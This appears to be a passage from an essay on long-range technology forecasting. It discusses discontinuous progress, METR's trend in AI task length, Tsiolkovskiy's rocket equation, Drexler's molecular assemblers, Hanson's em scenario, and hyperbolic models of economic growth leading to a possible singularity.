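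*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports on a search of 37 trends that found ten events that each clearly produced more than a century of progress at the earlier rate. They include the first atomic bombs and the first transatlantic telegraph cable, which in 1858 cut the time to send a message across the ocean from days to minutes or hours. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last revised 2020) lists 53 further events that were smaller or less certain.

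Under Farmer and Lafond's formula, events of this size are practically impossible. At a drift of −0.10, a century of progress in a single year is a shock of about 10 on the logarithmic scale, which is more than 60 standard deviations if the standard deviation of yearly shocks is 0.15. Yet Farmer and Lafond looked for unusually frequent extreme shocks in their data and found little evidence of them. The findings probably differ because Farmer and Lafond followed the cost of established products, while many of AI Impacts' trends are records, such as the largest ship or the most powerful explosive, which a single project can break.

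The AI Impacts figure of ten events in 37 trends, about one in four, is not a reliable base rate because the group did not choose the trends at random. According to *a prior for technological discontinuities*, an online post, the group began with technologies that somebody had suggested as possible jumps and kept the strongest candidates. The post makes a separate list of 50 technologies, judges that 12 had seen a big jump, and guesses that a third of those would survive a closer look. That makes 4 in 50, or 8%, which the post says might still be too high. Both figures cover the whole history of a technology, so the chance of a jump within any particular forty years is presumably lower, though it is hard to say by how much.

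The result also depends on what people measure. The atomic bomb was an enormous jump in explosive energy per kilogram, but not per dollar, because the first few bombs cost so much to develop and build. AI Impacts counted an event if it produced a jump in at least one interesting measure, so someone who tries enough measures will find more jumps.

Someone looking for smooth trends has the same freedom. Kott, Perconti and Leslie (2019), in *Discovering a Regularity*, studied more than 120 infantry weapons, from medieval bows to assault rifles. Projectile energy followed no regular trend over the centuries. Early handguns were worse than longbows in some ways. A handgun of about 1350 fired once every two minutes to an effective range of 25 metres, while a longbow of 1180 shot five arrows a minute to 75 metres. Kott and colleagues then combined speed, range, projectile mass and rate of fire into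 one score, and searched for the combination of weightings and growth curve that gave the best fit. The score rose smoothly for 800 years, at an accelerating rate. They extend the trend to 2050, but because they chose the weightings to produce a regular curve, its smoothness is only weak evidence that the trend will continue until then.

Better-known trends have milder versions of this problem. A television set or transistor from 1970 is very different from one made today, so a falling price per unit understates the progress. Many researchers still prefer to extend trends in computing, and forecasts about information technology scored better in the studies of old predictions. But Nagy and colleagues found that other technologies also improve exponentially, though more slowly.

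### The length of tasks that AI can complete

METR tracks one of the fastest current trends. It gives AI models tasks, mostly in software, and records how long skilled people take to do them. It then estimates the task length, measured in human time, at which a model succeeds half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) put this at 3.5 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. A later correction lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%.

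Published doubling times for task length range from about 207 days to 89 days, depending on the years included. *Time Horizon 1.1* alone gives about 196 days for the whole series since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. The shorter recent times could mean that progress has sped up, or that a short series gives an unreliable rate. A forecast that uses 207 days multiplies task length by 3.4 in a year, while one that uses 89 days multiplies it by 17.

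In May 2026 METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and said that its current tasks can't reliably measure anything above 16 hours. If the published figures level off, the reason might only be that METR lacks long enough tasks.

Several recent estimates put the doubling time of task length at about four months. Forty years at that rate would be 120 doublings, or growth by a factor of about 10^36, but the measure would stop making sense long before then. Starting from 16 hours, task length would pass 80,000 hours, a full forty-year career, after about four years. Nobody can time a person on a task that takes longer than a working life, so researchers would have to switch to another measure, such as the output of a team or an institution, whose doubling time could be quite different.

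The error formula supports the same conclusion. With only two years of data behind the fastest rate and a forty-year horizon, its two terms are 40 and 800, so about 95% of the variance would come from not knowing the drift. The formula also assumes that the drift stays constant, which it can't do here.

The trend is still useful for forecasting the next few years. A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, or 3.4 doublings beyond 16 hours. Counting from March 2026, when METR tested Claude Mythos Preview, AI would reach month-long tasks in early 2027 at the fastest published rate and in early 2028 at the slowest. Even the slowest rate implies substantial change, and someone who expects progress to stop before then should be able to name what will stop it. The dates are close enough to check if METR or someone else builds tests with long enough tasks. They apply to tasks like the ones in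 the tests, which are tidier than most jobs.

The trend supports a much weaker claim about 2066. If it continues for even five more years, AI will be able to complete tasks longer than any that one person could finish. A forecast for the following 35 years will then depend on what such systems can do and what limits them, and we cannot infer either from the doubling time.

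## How can one reason about technologies that nobody has built?

A technology that nobody has built has no record of costs or performance to extend, so forecasters have to start from something else. They can use a list of possible designs, one bold assumption whose consequences they can work out, or the laws of physics, which have produced the clearest success.

### The rocket equation

In 1898 Konstantin Tsiolkovskiy, a Russian schoolteacher, wrote an article on how a machine could carry people into space. *Exploration of the Universe with Reaction Machines* (Tsiolkovskiy, 1903) begins by ruling out balloons and cannons. A small hydrogen balloon lifting one kilogram of instruments to 27 km would need an envelope one-fifth as heavy as cigarette paper. A cannon as tall as the Eiffel Tower could in theory fire a shell to 300 km, but everything inside the shell would weigh about a thousand times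 as much as usual while it was in the barrel. A rocket carries its own propellant, so it can speed up gently.

He then worked out how much propellant it would need. A rocket gains speed by pushing exhaust backward. Suppose the exhaust leaves at speed u relative to the rocket. When a rocket of mass m expels a small amount of mass dm, conservation of momentum gives its gain in speed, dv:

m × dv = u × dm

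Each small gain therefore depends on the fraction of its remaining mass that the rocket expels. Adding up the gains until the propellant runs out gives the total change in speed, v:

v = u × ln(full mass ÷ empty mass)

Rearranging this gives the weight of rocket needed for a particular journey:

full mass ÷ empty mass = e^(v/u)

A craft in low orbit travels at about 7.8 km/s, and overcoming gravity and air resistance on the way up takes the equivalent of another 1.5 to 2 km/s. The table is for a total of 9.4 km/s and a rocket that keeps its tanks and engines the whole way.

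| Propellant | Exhaust speed | Full mass ÷ empty mass | Share of full mass that is propellant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gunpowder | about 1 km/s | 12,100 | 99.99% |
| Kerosene and oxygen | about 3.4 km/s | 16 | 94% |
| Hydrogen and oxygen, modern engine | 4.4 km/s | 8.5 | 88% |
| Hydrogen and oxygen, Tsiolkovskiy's assumption | 5.7 km/s | 5.2 | 81% |

Real rockets come close to these figures. In *Tyranny of the Rocket Equation*, the astronaut Don Pettit writes that a rocket ready to launch into orbit is 85 to 90% propellant and less than 2% payload.

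Tsiolkovskiy was too optimistic about the details. He calculated that propellant weighing three times as much as the rest of the rocket would almost be enough for orbit, but he assumed that all the heat from burning hydrogen would turn into motion, and he left gravity and air resistance for later in the article. With a modern engine and a realistic launch, the propellant has to weigh about 7.5 times as much as the rest. His conclusion would have been wrong if gunpowder were the best possible propellant, but it held despite this error because engineers can build light enough tanks and engines, and can make the job easier by dropping empty stages on the way up.

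Sputnik reached orbit in 1957, 54 years after the article appeared. A reader in 1903 could have understood the equation perfectly and still been wrong to predict a satellite within forty years. The equation relates mass to speed and has no term for how many engineers will work on the problem or who will pay them. Tsiolkovskiy thought that a solution would take a thousand times more work than he had done. Sputnik rode on a missile that the Soviet Union had developed to carry nuclear warheads.

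### Drexler's molecular machines

The engineer K. Eric Drexler calls this kind of work "exploratory engineering" and takes Tsiolkovskiy as his model. Drexler himself studied machines that build things molecule by molecule.

The idea goes back to a December 1959 talk by the physicist Richard Feynman. He argued that no law of physics prevents people from arranging atoms one at a time, and offered two prizes of $1,000 for steps in that direction. An engineer won the first within a year by building an electric motor less than half a millimetre across. The second, for shrinking a page of text by a factor of 25,000 in each dimension, went unclaimed until 1985. Feynman was right that both tasks were possible, but the second took about 25 times as long as the first.

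Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986) described an "assembler", a machine smaller than a living cell that would build products, including copies of itself, from atoms and molecules. In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004), Freitas and Merkle quote his sketch of an advanced version with a million atoms, up to ten thousand moving parts and a robot arm a hundred atoms long. The arm would push molecules together, supplying the energy for reactions that would not otherwise happen. Freitas and Merkle point out that Drexler did not claim assemblers could build everything that could exist.

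His technical book *Nanosystems* (1992) tried to show that such machines obey known physics. One worry is that heat makes everything at this scale shake. A simple formula gives the typical error in the position of an arm's tip:

error = √(k_B × T ÷ stiffness)

Here T is temperature and k_B is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature to energy. At room temperature, an arm with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre has a typical error of about 0.02 nanometres. Neighbouring carbon atoms in diamond are about 0.15 nanometres apart. If the arm fails whenever it strays by more than half that distance, it will fail about once in 6,500 attempts, or about 150 times in building a machine of a million atoms. An arm four times as stiff has half the typical error and fails less than once in a trillion attempts. Calculations like this led Drexler to design his machines out of stiff, diamond-like materials.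 They show that heat alone does not rule out an assembler, but they do not show how to make one.

The best-known critic was the chemist Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize in 1996. MIT Technology Review describes him as convinced that control over materials down to a few atoms or molecules would have an immense impact, but in 2001 he made two objections to assemblers. A chemical reaction involves many atoms at once, so an assembler would need more "fingers" to control them than there is room for. The fingers would also stick to the atoms they held. Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers, and that ribosomes, the parts of a cell that make proteins, already assemble molecules precisely without them. Smalley answered that the machinery of cells works in water and can't make steel or silicon crystals.

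Smalley's motives for his attack have no bearing on the chemistry, even if, as the Foresight Institute (which Drexler co-founded) claims, he feared that public alarm about self-copying machines would threaten government funding. Evidence from experiments is more useful. In 2003 a team at Osaka University used the tip of a microscope to pull single silicon atoms out of a surface and put others back, by mechanical force alone. This weakens the claim that such positioning is impossible, but the experiment worked with only one element, and at one atom a minute, a million atoms would take almost two years. A committee of the US National Academies reviewed the theory in 2006 and concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict how fast or accurate such machines might become.

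### What Drexler predicted, and when

According to Reason's *It's a Small, Small World*, Drexler hated to predict how quickly people would accomplish things. At a 1992 hearing, Senator Al Gore asked him how long nanotechnology would take, which the article says was the question everyone asked first.

Drexler gave dates anyway. Reviewing *Engines of Creation*, the roboticist Hans Moravec reported Drexler's estimate as under fifty years, which means before 2036 if counted from 1986, and agreed with it. In 1995, Drexler was one of seven futurists who made forecasts about thirty years ahead. He expected full assemblers, revived frozen patients and human minds running on computers by 2026. These bolder forecasts have failed, and a later comparison ranked him last of the seven. His allies Freitas and Merkle thought in 2004 that a first assembler was plausible in one to two decades, but the second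 decade ended in 2024 without one.

In 1997, almost forty years after Feynman's talk, Pescovitz's *Scientists Pursue an Atomic Bricklayer* reported that practical applications were still scarce. Forty years after Drexler's book there are many more, but nobody has built a general-purpose assembler, and most of the applications came from methods other than the ones he proposed. Chip factories lay down films a few atoms thick, physicists can place single phosphorus atoms in silicon, and biochemists fold DNA into shapes they choose in advance.

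In *My Critique Of Drexler*, published on Overcoming Bias in 2013, the economist Robin Hanson guessed that people had covered 10 to 30% of the distance to full nanotechnology in 27 years, without noticeable acceleration, and that one to three centuries remained. At a constant rate, his percentages imply between 63 and 243 more years. He also pointed out that Drexler's physics would be consistent with progress continuing at the same rate for a few centuries, or at a tenth of that rate for millennia, so Drexler could be right that the technology is possible and still misjudge its arrival by a thousand years.

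*Engines of Creation* did better with a technology much closer to existing products. It predicted a worldwide system of linked documents, and the web opened to the public five years later.

### One failed design does not sink a technology

Smalley's argument about fingers is an example of a common mistake, which the essayist Gwern Branwen analyses in *Technology Forecasting*. A critic notes that a machine needs parts A, B and C, shows that A will not work, and concludes that nobody will ever build the machine. But the critic has refuted only one design, and engineers may find a substitute for A or a different machine that does the same job without it. A physicist in the 1940s could have proved that vacuum tubes would soon stop shrinking, but computers kept improving because engineers switched to transistors.

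The chance that at least one design works grows with the number of separate designs, just as a small yearly chance accumulates over decades. If five independent designs each have a 20% chance of working, there is a 67% chance that at least one does, even though each will probably fail. But designs often share a weakness. If all five also need the same new material, and it has a 30% chance of existing, that chance drops to 20%, and adding more designs that need the material can't raise it above 30%.

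Branwen therefore accepts two kinds of argument against a whole technology. The first is proof that a law of nature makes the goal itself impossible, and the second is evidence that every way of reaching it requires the same difficult step.

People can easily mistake a limit on one design for a limit on what any design can achieve. A solar cell made only of silicon can turn at most about 29% of sunlight into electricity, but cells that add a layer of a second material have already passed 34% in the laboratory. Good panels on sale reach about 23%, so a forecaster who applied the silicon limit to all solar panels would wrongly conclude that they can improve by only another quarter.

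Branwen's examples of trying several routes at once include the Manhattan Project, the Apollo programme and Edison's light bulb, all of which succeeded. Fusion power is a counterexample. Since the 1950s physicists have tried ring-shaped, twisted and open-ended magnetic chambers, powerful lasers and several other designs, and none has yet produced electricity for sale. These designs share a bottleneck of the kind Branwen describes, because they all have to heat fuel to tens of millions of degrees or more and hold it together long enough to burn.

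A related dispute concerns forecasts that multiply the probabilities of many steps. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, estimated the chance that AI could do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less by 2043. They listed ten steps, from inventing the algorithms (60%) to avoiding a severe depression (95%), and multiplied the probabilities to get 0.4%. They admit that multiplying ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds".

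They reply that their steps are general enough to cover every route, and that each probability assumes the earlier steps have succeeded. This is only partly convincing. One step, given a 40% chance, requires AI to learn faster than people. That may be unnecessary, since a system that learned slowly could pass its skills to unlimited copies. But removing this step raises the total probability only to 1%, and also removing the step about cheap robots raises it to 1.7%. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts, whose definition leaves out physical work and allows a higher cost, implied about 20% by 2039. Most of the disagreement is therefore about the individual probabilities, particularly the 16% that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave to AI becoming cheap enough to run, and less about alternative routes.

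### Listing every design

Morphological analysis is a way to search for the alternatives that critics overlook. Fritz Zwicky, a Swiss astronomer who also worked on jet engines, developed it in the 1940s. The analyst lists the functions a system has to perform and the options for each one, then examines every combination, including those that look odd.

The grid below applies the method to supplying solar electricity at night.

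| Function | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 | Option 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collect sunlight | On roofs | In deserts | In orbit | |
| Store energy | Batteries | Water pumped uphill | Hydrogen | No storage |
| Deliver electricity | Local wires | Cables between continents | Microwave beam | |

There are 3 × 4 × 3 = 36 combinations. Some make no sense, because collectors in orbit can't use wires, collectors on the ground don't need a beam, and local wires without storage supply nothing at night. Ruling these out leaves 18, including the familiar option of batteries charged from the roof. The 18 also include two ways to do without storage: a cable from a continent where it is daytime, and satellites that stay in sunlight almost all the time and beam the power down. Engineers have studied both seriously, and someone who thought only about better batteries would have missed them.

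A larger grid, with ten functions and five options for each, produces almost ten million combinations, too many to check one by one. Analysts usually check pairs of options instead, which takes only 1,125 judgments, and discard every combination that contains an incompatible pair.

The grid can't contain an option that nobody has thought of, so it protects better against what Clarke called failures of nerve than against what he called failures of imagination. Nobody filling in a row for energy sources in 1900 could have written "nuclear reactor". The method also gives no reason to expect one surviving combination before another.

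### Designs that work and never get used

The opposite of Branwen's mistake is to assume that somebody will build whatever engineers can build. During the 1960s, American engineers ran nuclear rocket engines on test stands in Nevada. A reactor heated hydrogen, which left the engine at about 8 km/s, nearly twice the exhaust speed of the best chemical engines. To leave low Earth orbit for Mars, a craft must speed up by about 4.3 km/s. By the rocket equation, a craft with a chemical engine would have to be about 62% propellant at the start, and one with a nuclear engine only about 41%. The government cancelled the programme in 1973, when it no longer planned to send people to Mars, and the engine never flew.

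Assemblers may also have lacked support. The United States has spent billions of dollars on nanotechnology, mostly on materials, chips and medicine, but no government has paid for a large programme to build an assembler. The absence of assemblers in 2026 is therefore strong evidence against Drexler's dates but much weaker evidence against his physics.

The essay *are technologies inevitable* describes technologies as combinations of earlier ones, so the number of possibilities is enormous, and people have explored them haphazardly. The few inventions that get an early lead, often by accident, attract more users and investment and pull further ahead. The essay also gives the opposing case that useful inventions may be a small part of the possibilities, and that inventors may be able to reach them by many routes.

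### Changing one thing and working out the rest

In *The Age of Em* (2016), Hanson sets aside the question of feasibility. He assumes that engineers learn to scan a human brain in enough detail to run a working copy, which he calls an "em", on a computer, and that they do so before they can build equally capable AI in some other way. He then applies ordinary economics and, as far as possible, assumes nothing else new.

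Hanson's argument about wages shows how this works. Suppose an em can do work that pays $50 an hour, and its computer costs $5 an hour to run. Whoever makes another copy gains $45 an hour, so people keep making copies. Each copy adds to the supply of workers and lowers wages, until an hour's work pays little more than $5. People who live on wages can no longer earn enough to survive, while people who own computers, land or shares grow rich. Growth also speeds up, because factories can make workers as fast as they make machines, whereas children take twenty years to grow up. Hanson thinks the economy might double every month or so.

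The most obvious criticism is that the technologies look unlikely to arrive in the order he assumes. In 2024 biologists published a complete wiring diagram of a fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has roughly 600,000 times as many, and a wiring diagram is still far from a working copy. Meanwhile, companies sell AI that writes programs and holds conversations, which they built without scanning brains.

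Critics also doubt that present-day economics and psychology would still apply. Hanson's data come from people, who can't copy themselves as ems could. Their owners might soon edit ems into something much less human, and governments might forbid copying or give ems the right to refuse work. Social change is Hanson's main subject, so he avoids the mistake of the 1950s writers who imagined new spaceships but left households unchanged. He does, however, hold human nature largely constant. The length of his argument is another weakness, because a long chain of inferences, like Gordon and Helmer's scenario for 1984, can be unlikely as a whole even if each part is likely.

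Some of his conclusions depend on only a small part of his scenario. The argument about wages requires only workers that are cheap to copy, so it would apply equally to AI that could do every job, whatever its design. But his account of how ems would choose their friends depends on their having human minds. A reader who rejects brain emulation can therefore still learn from the book by checking which conclusions rely on it.

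### Dates and demand

Branwen's *Timing Technology* agrees with the online post on old predictions: people are better at judging whether a technology is feasible than when it will arrive. It adds that the first companies to attempt a product usually fail. *Don't Count Society Out* (Brown and Duguid, 2001) argues that society shapes technologies as they develop, and that forecasters who look only at the technology come to see its path as inevitable.

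The timing of a technology matters even when the technology would be very powerful, though some forecasters have hoped it would matter less. The computer scientist Marvin Minsky wrote in his foreword to Drexler's *Engines Of Creation* that once people could stack atoms at will, fifty years might bring more change than all the time since the Middle Ages. Because those fifty years start only when people gain that ability, it matters a great deal to anyone planning for 2066 whether that happens in 2030 or 2130.

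A forecaster can separate these questions by giving each its own probability. Suppose there is a 90% chance that physics permits some version of a technology, a 30% chance that someone will build one within forty years if physics permits it, and a 50% chance that people will use it widely within that time if it is built. The chance of wide use within forty years is then 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.5, or 13.5%. Each figure covers every possible design, which avoids the critic's mistake of rejecting a technology because one version fails. A proof that the physics works, as good as Tsiolkovskiy's, would raise the total only to 15%, while news that a government had decided to fund the work could easily double it.

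## Does the long history of growth point to a singularity?

A forecaster can also extrapolate the growth of the whole human population or economy rather than of particular technologies. Over thousands of years both have tended to grow faster as they became larger, and some curves fitted to that history reach infinity in this century.

The most famous of these curves appeared in the journal *Science* in November 1960. Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and fitted this formula:

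population = 1.79 × 10^11 ÷ (2026.87 − year)^0.99

The formula matched estimates of past world population to within about 7%. Its denominator reaches zero at 2026.87, or Friday, 13 November 2026, when the predicted population becomes infinite. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), David Roodman takes the choice of an unlucky Friday as a sign that Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues were joking about the date. Their advice to cut the average family to just above two children was serious.

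| Year | Formula (billions) | Counted population (billions) | Yearly growth the formula requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.5% |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 | 1.9% |
| 1987 | 4.7 | 5.0 | 2.5% |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 | 3.7% |
| 2020 | 27 | 7.8 | 14% |
| Start of 2026 | 205 | 8.3 | 114% |

For a generation, the world's population was larger than the formula predicted. Stuart Umpleby's 1987 follow-up in *Science* was titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". In the mid-1990s the formula's prediction passed the actual population, and it then rose far above it.

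The trend broke because women had fewer children. The world average fell from about five per woman in the early 1950s to about two and a half in the late 2010s. Population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since fallen by more than half. In most countries couples chose smaller families without the control mechanism that von Foerster and his colleagues had imagined governments would need to slow growth.

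Even without that change, the formula could not have lasted much longer. Births have never made a country's population grow faster than about 4% a year for long, and the formula requires faster growth than that from about 2002. A reader in 1960 could have worked out that it would fail at least 24 years before its final date.

The blog post *End of the world in 2026?* points out that a curve of the same kind reaching infinity around 2100 also fits the data reasonably well.

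### Why growth might feed on itself

In ordinary exponential growth, the percentage growth rate does not depend on population size. Two towns that each grow by 1% a year would still grow by 1% a year if they merged. In the 1960 formula, the rate rises with population, which implies that people help one another to multiply. Von Foerster and his colleagues thought they did so through communication, which lets people act together against hunger and other dangers.

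Economists later emphasized ideas. Only one person can eat a particular loaf, but once somebody works out how to grow more wheat, every farmer can use the method. A larger population has more people who might think of something useful, and each idea then benefits more people. Until about 1800 most people lived barely above subsistence, and better farming mostly increased the population rather than incomes. The larger population then produced more ideas, which allowed it to grow further.

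In Roodman's example, an economy starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation, people invest enough to add one unit to each input. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, so output reaches 4. The next generation can invest four times as much, which raises every input from 2 to 6 and output to 36. The generation after that raises every input to 42 and output to 1,764.

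Output therefore multiplies by 4, then by 9, then by 49. If technology had stayed at one unit, output would have grown exponentially, from 1 to 2, 4 and 8. The acceleration comes entirely from investment in technology.

### The mathematics of reaching infinity

The general equation for growth that depends on size is:

dY/dt = a × Y^(1+b)

Y is the size of the population or economy, dY/dt is how much it increases per year, and a and b are constants. Dividing both sides by Y gives the growth rate, a × Y^b. If b is 1, the growth rate doubles when Y doubles. If b is 0.5, it rises by about 41%.

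Solving the equation for any b other than zero gives:

Y^(−b) = (starting Y)^(−b) − a × b × t

When b is positive, Y^(−b) gets smaller as Y gets larger. The equation lowers it by the same amount every year, so it must reach zero at a definite date, and Y is infinite when it does. If g is today's growth rate, the time left is:

years to infinity = 1 ÷ (b × g)

An economy growing by 3% a year would reach a singularity in 33 years if b is 1 and in 333 years if b is 0.1. It would reach one eventually for any b above zero.

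When b is zero, the growth rate is always a, and Y grows exponentially. It eventually exceeds any number but is never infinite. When b is negative, Y still grows, but its growth rate falls as Y rises. With b at −1, Y increases by the same amount every year, so its graph is a straight line.

The table starts every path at 3% a year.

| b | Size after 40 years | Size after 100 years | Infinite after |
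|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | already infinite | already infinite | 33 years |
| 0.55 | 7.1 times | already infinite | 61 years |
| 0.1 | 3.6 times | 35 times | 333 years |
| 0 | 3.3 times | 20 times | never |
| −1 | 2.2 times | 4 times | never |

The 1960 formula has a b of about 1. Ben Garfinkel's 2020 essay *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* examined the idea that growth rates rose with the size of the world economy from the beginning of farming until the twentieth century. The essay mostly used the strict version of this idea, in which b is exactly 1. Roodman replied in a comment on the essay that evidence against a b of 1 is beside the point, because any b above zero leads to a singularity. He is right about the mathematics, but the size of b matters a great deal for a forty-year forecast, because growth with a b of 0.1 would be hard to tell apart from ordinary exponential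 growth for most of that time.

### Hanson's three eras

Robin Hanson, who wrote *The Age of Em*, reads the same history as a few long periods of steady growth separated by jumps in the growth rate. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, used 54 estimates of world output covering two million years. The table gives the results of the model he preferred in his May 2000 revision.

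| Era | Output doubles every | Begins to dominate | Output grew by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | about 480 |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BC | about 190 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | more than 590 so far |

In this model, farming replaced hunting fairly abruptly because the two competed for land and labour. Industry and farming helped each other, so the shift from farming to industry was gradual and, in the model, still under way in 2000. That is why industry could multiply output by a factor of 590 before it began to dominate.

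The farming economy grew 246 times as fast as the hunting economy, and the industrial economy grew 144 times as fast as the farming economy. Hanson assumed the next jump would be similar in size. Dividing the industrial economy's doubling time of 6.3 years by 246 or 144 gives a new doubling time of 1.3 or 2.3 weeks. At the slower rate, the economy would grow more in about six years than it had in the previous two million.

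Hanson's dates for the jump are much less precise. If the industrial era multiplied output only as much as the hunting or farming era did, it should have ended in 1996 or 1976. Under other assumptions, it would end in 2067, 2072, 2075 or 2120. By the final version of December 2000, he wrote only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new era within a century.

Hanson also tested his approach on data that stopped in 1900. A simpler version of the model, which adds four exponential curves together, forecast that output would grow 35-fold in the twentieth century, and it grew 37-fold. The version he preferred forecast 22-fold growth. The first result is less impressive than it looks, because he chose the type of model after seeing data for the whole twentieth century.

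The years since 2000 are a fairer test, and the preferred model has not done well. It predicts that in 2020, when industry begins to dominate, the economy should grow at the average of the farming and industrial rates, or about 5.5% a year. World output only doubled between 2000 and 2019, which is 3.7% a year.

Two jumps are also a very small sample for predicting a third. Hanson added another case by counting the growth of animal brains over 550 million years as a separate era, but brain growth is a different kind of thing from economic growth.

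### Roodman's random histories

*On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2020) keeps the hyperbolic equation but adds a random shock to the economy at every moment, so that a plague or a lucky invention affects all later growth. In some runs of the model the economy takes off before 3000 BC, and in others it has not taken off by AD 5000.

He fitted the model to estimates of world output from 10,000 BC, when it was about $1.6 billion in 1990 prices, to 2019, when it was $73.6 trillion. The best-fitting value of b was 0.55. Most of the real data points fall near the middle of the range of simulated histories. The model's median date for infinite output is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either side.

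Roodman had hoped that randomness would make a singularity possible without making it certain. But starting from 2019, the model gives a chance of about 1 in 10^69 that output never becomes infinite. That figure assumes the equation is correct, and the chance that it is wrong is much larger.

The fitted curve passes close to the level of output in 2019 but is much too steep there. With b at 0.55 and 28 years between 2019 and 2047, the formula for years to infinity implies that the economy should have been growing by about 6.5% a year in 2019. It was actually growing about half that fast. If b stays at 0.55 but the calculation starts from today's growth of about 3%, infinity comes in the late 2080s instead.

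Roodman found the same problem with a different test. For each date, he fitted the model to the earlier data and compared the next actual figure with the model's simulations. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was higher than in at least 90% of the simulated histories, so the industrial revolution was a sharper change than the model's smooth curve predicts. Every figure since 1990 has been unexpectedly low.

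Slow growth since 1990 counts against Roodman's curve, which should be steepening every year. It counts much less against Hanson's eras, in which growth stays steady until a new era starts. In one of his illustrations, the new era adds less than 0.4% to the growth rate in 2040 and then dominates the economy within a few years. A theory of sudden jumps is therefore easier to reconcile with decades of slow growth, but for the same reason it offers very little warning of a jump and is hard for sceptics to test beforehand.

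### Ancient guesses

Nobody measured world output in 5000 BC, so Roodman estimated it by multiplying rough population figures by an assumed subsistence income of $400 a person. Before 1500, he filled many gaps by assuming that incomes rose and fell with population. Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who compiled the population figures, joked that they had occasionally made numbers up. One database he used puts the uncertainty in population at 25% in 1700, 75% in AD 1 and 100% in 10,000 BC.

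These errors affect the dates less than one might expect. When Roodman lowered all the figures in line with their uncertainty, by nearly two-thirds for the oldest ones, the median date moved from 2047 to 2050. When he raised them in the same way, it moved to 2043. Including data from before 10,000 BC, or using yearly figures after 1950, gave medians between 2041 and 2060.

These checks move the ancient figures up or down together, so they don't test what happens if the shape of the curve is wrong. Choosing between smooth acceleration and a few jumps requires knowing whether growth sped up between, say, 3000 BC and AD 1500, the centuries with the poorest data. Much of the argument that followed Garfinkel's essay was about this choice. Hanson's model missed the data by an average of 1.7%, compared with 10% for a hyperbolic curve, but it has eight adjustable numbers and a simple hyperbola has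 only two or three. In Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, Karnofsky judges that the past data fit accelerating growth reasonably well but ambiguously.

If the jumps in growth were one-off events, no smooth law lies behind them. People domesticated crops once and learned to use fossil fuels and systematic science once. A curve drawn through those two changes will look like a law of acceleration even if no comparable discovery remains.

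### Fewer children and harder ideas

The old feedback depended on extra output leading to extra people, but extra output no longer has that effect. Roodman follows economists who think better technology made education more valuable, so parents had fewer children and spent more on each. When he fitted his model to population alone, the median date for infinity moved to 2175. The United Nations expects the population to peak at a little over 10 billion in the 2080s. The number of researchers can still grow for a while after that, as more countries become rich enough to train them, but it can't grow faster than the population forever.

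New ideas also take more work than they used to. Roodman cites 2020 research which found that the return on American spending on innovation had fallen for decades. In his model, those results mean that each doubling of technology cuts the new technology a dollar buys to about an eighth. With his illustrative numbers, growth would still explode unless each doubling cut the return to less than 1/512 of its previous level, because a richer economy can spend so much more on research. But the model has labour growing with output, and falling birth rates have ended that pattern.

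Two recent papers point to an even stronger slowdown. Economists usually assume that productivity, the output from a given amount of labour and capital, grows by a constant percentage. Philippon (2022), in *Additive Growth*, found that it grows by a constant amount, which means a b of −1. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, found the same across countries and periods, and also found that professional forecasts fit a straight line better than an exponential curve.

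Over forty years, the difference between linear and compound growth is modest. If productivity rises each year by 1% of today's level, it ends up 40% higher, compared with 49% if it compounds. The finding matters more for the question of a singularity, because it suggests that recent productivity gains have not made later gains larger. For the distant past, though, Philippon describes a series of straight lines whose slope occasionally changes. That looks more like Hanson's eras than Roodman's curve, and it leaves open whether the slope could change again.

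Standard economic theory doesn't show that steady growth will continue. Roodman points out that the usual textbook model predicts steady growth because its inventors assumed that technology and the workforce grow at fixed rates for reasons outside the model. When he let the model's economy invest output in technology and people as it does in factories, steady growth became practically impossible, and the economy either took off or decayed. The best evidence for continued steady growth is that the richest countries have grown fairly steadily for about two centuries.

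### Could automation restore the feedback?

If population no longer grows with output, machines that do people's work might multiply instead, as copied brains do in *The Age of Em*. *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth*, from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), describes this loop, in which capital produces output that pays for more capital. Economic models typically predict explosive growth once capital can substitute very effectively for labour.

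Suppose $100 of machines can produce $40 of goods a year with no human workers, and their owners spend half of that on more machines. The stock of machines then grows by 20% a year, ignoring wear. Today it couldn't grow that fast for long, because there would soon be too few people to operate the machines. If research later doubles what each machine produces, growth rises to 40%, and the extra output pays for more research. This is the old loop with machines in place of people. The intelligence explosion hypothesis is a narrower version, in which the machines mainly improve themselves.

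The main obstacle to a singularity is work that machines can't do. If people still have to do a tenth of the work in every product, and do it no faster than before, output per person can rise at most tenfold, even if machines do the rest instantly and for free. That increase would transform the world, but it would not be a singularity.

The economist William Nordhaus looked for signs of such a loop in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021). The answer depends on whether computing can replace other inputs or only complement them. If it can replace them, productivity growth should be speeding up, owners of capital should be receiving a growing share of income, and computers and software should be making up a growing share of the capital stock. Most of his tests came out negative, and he concluded that a singularity was not near.

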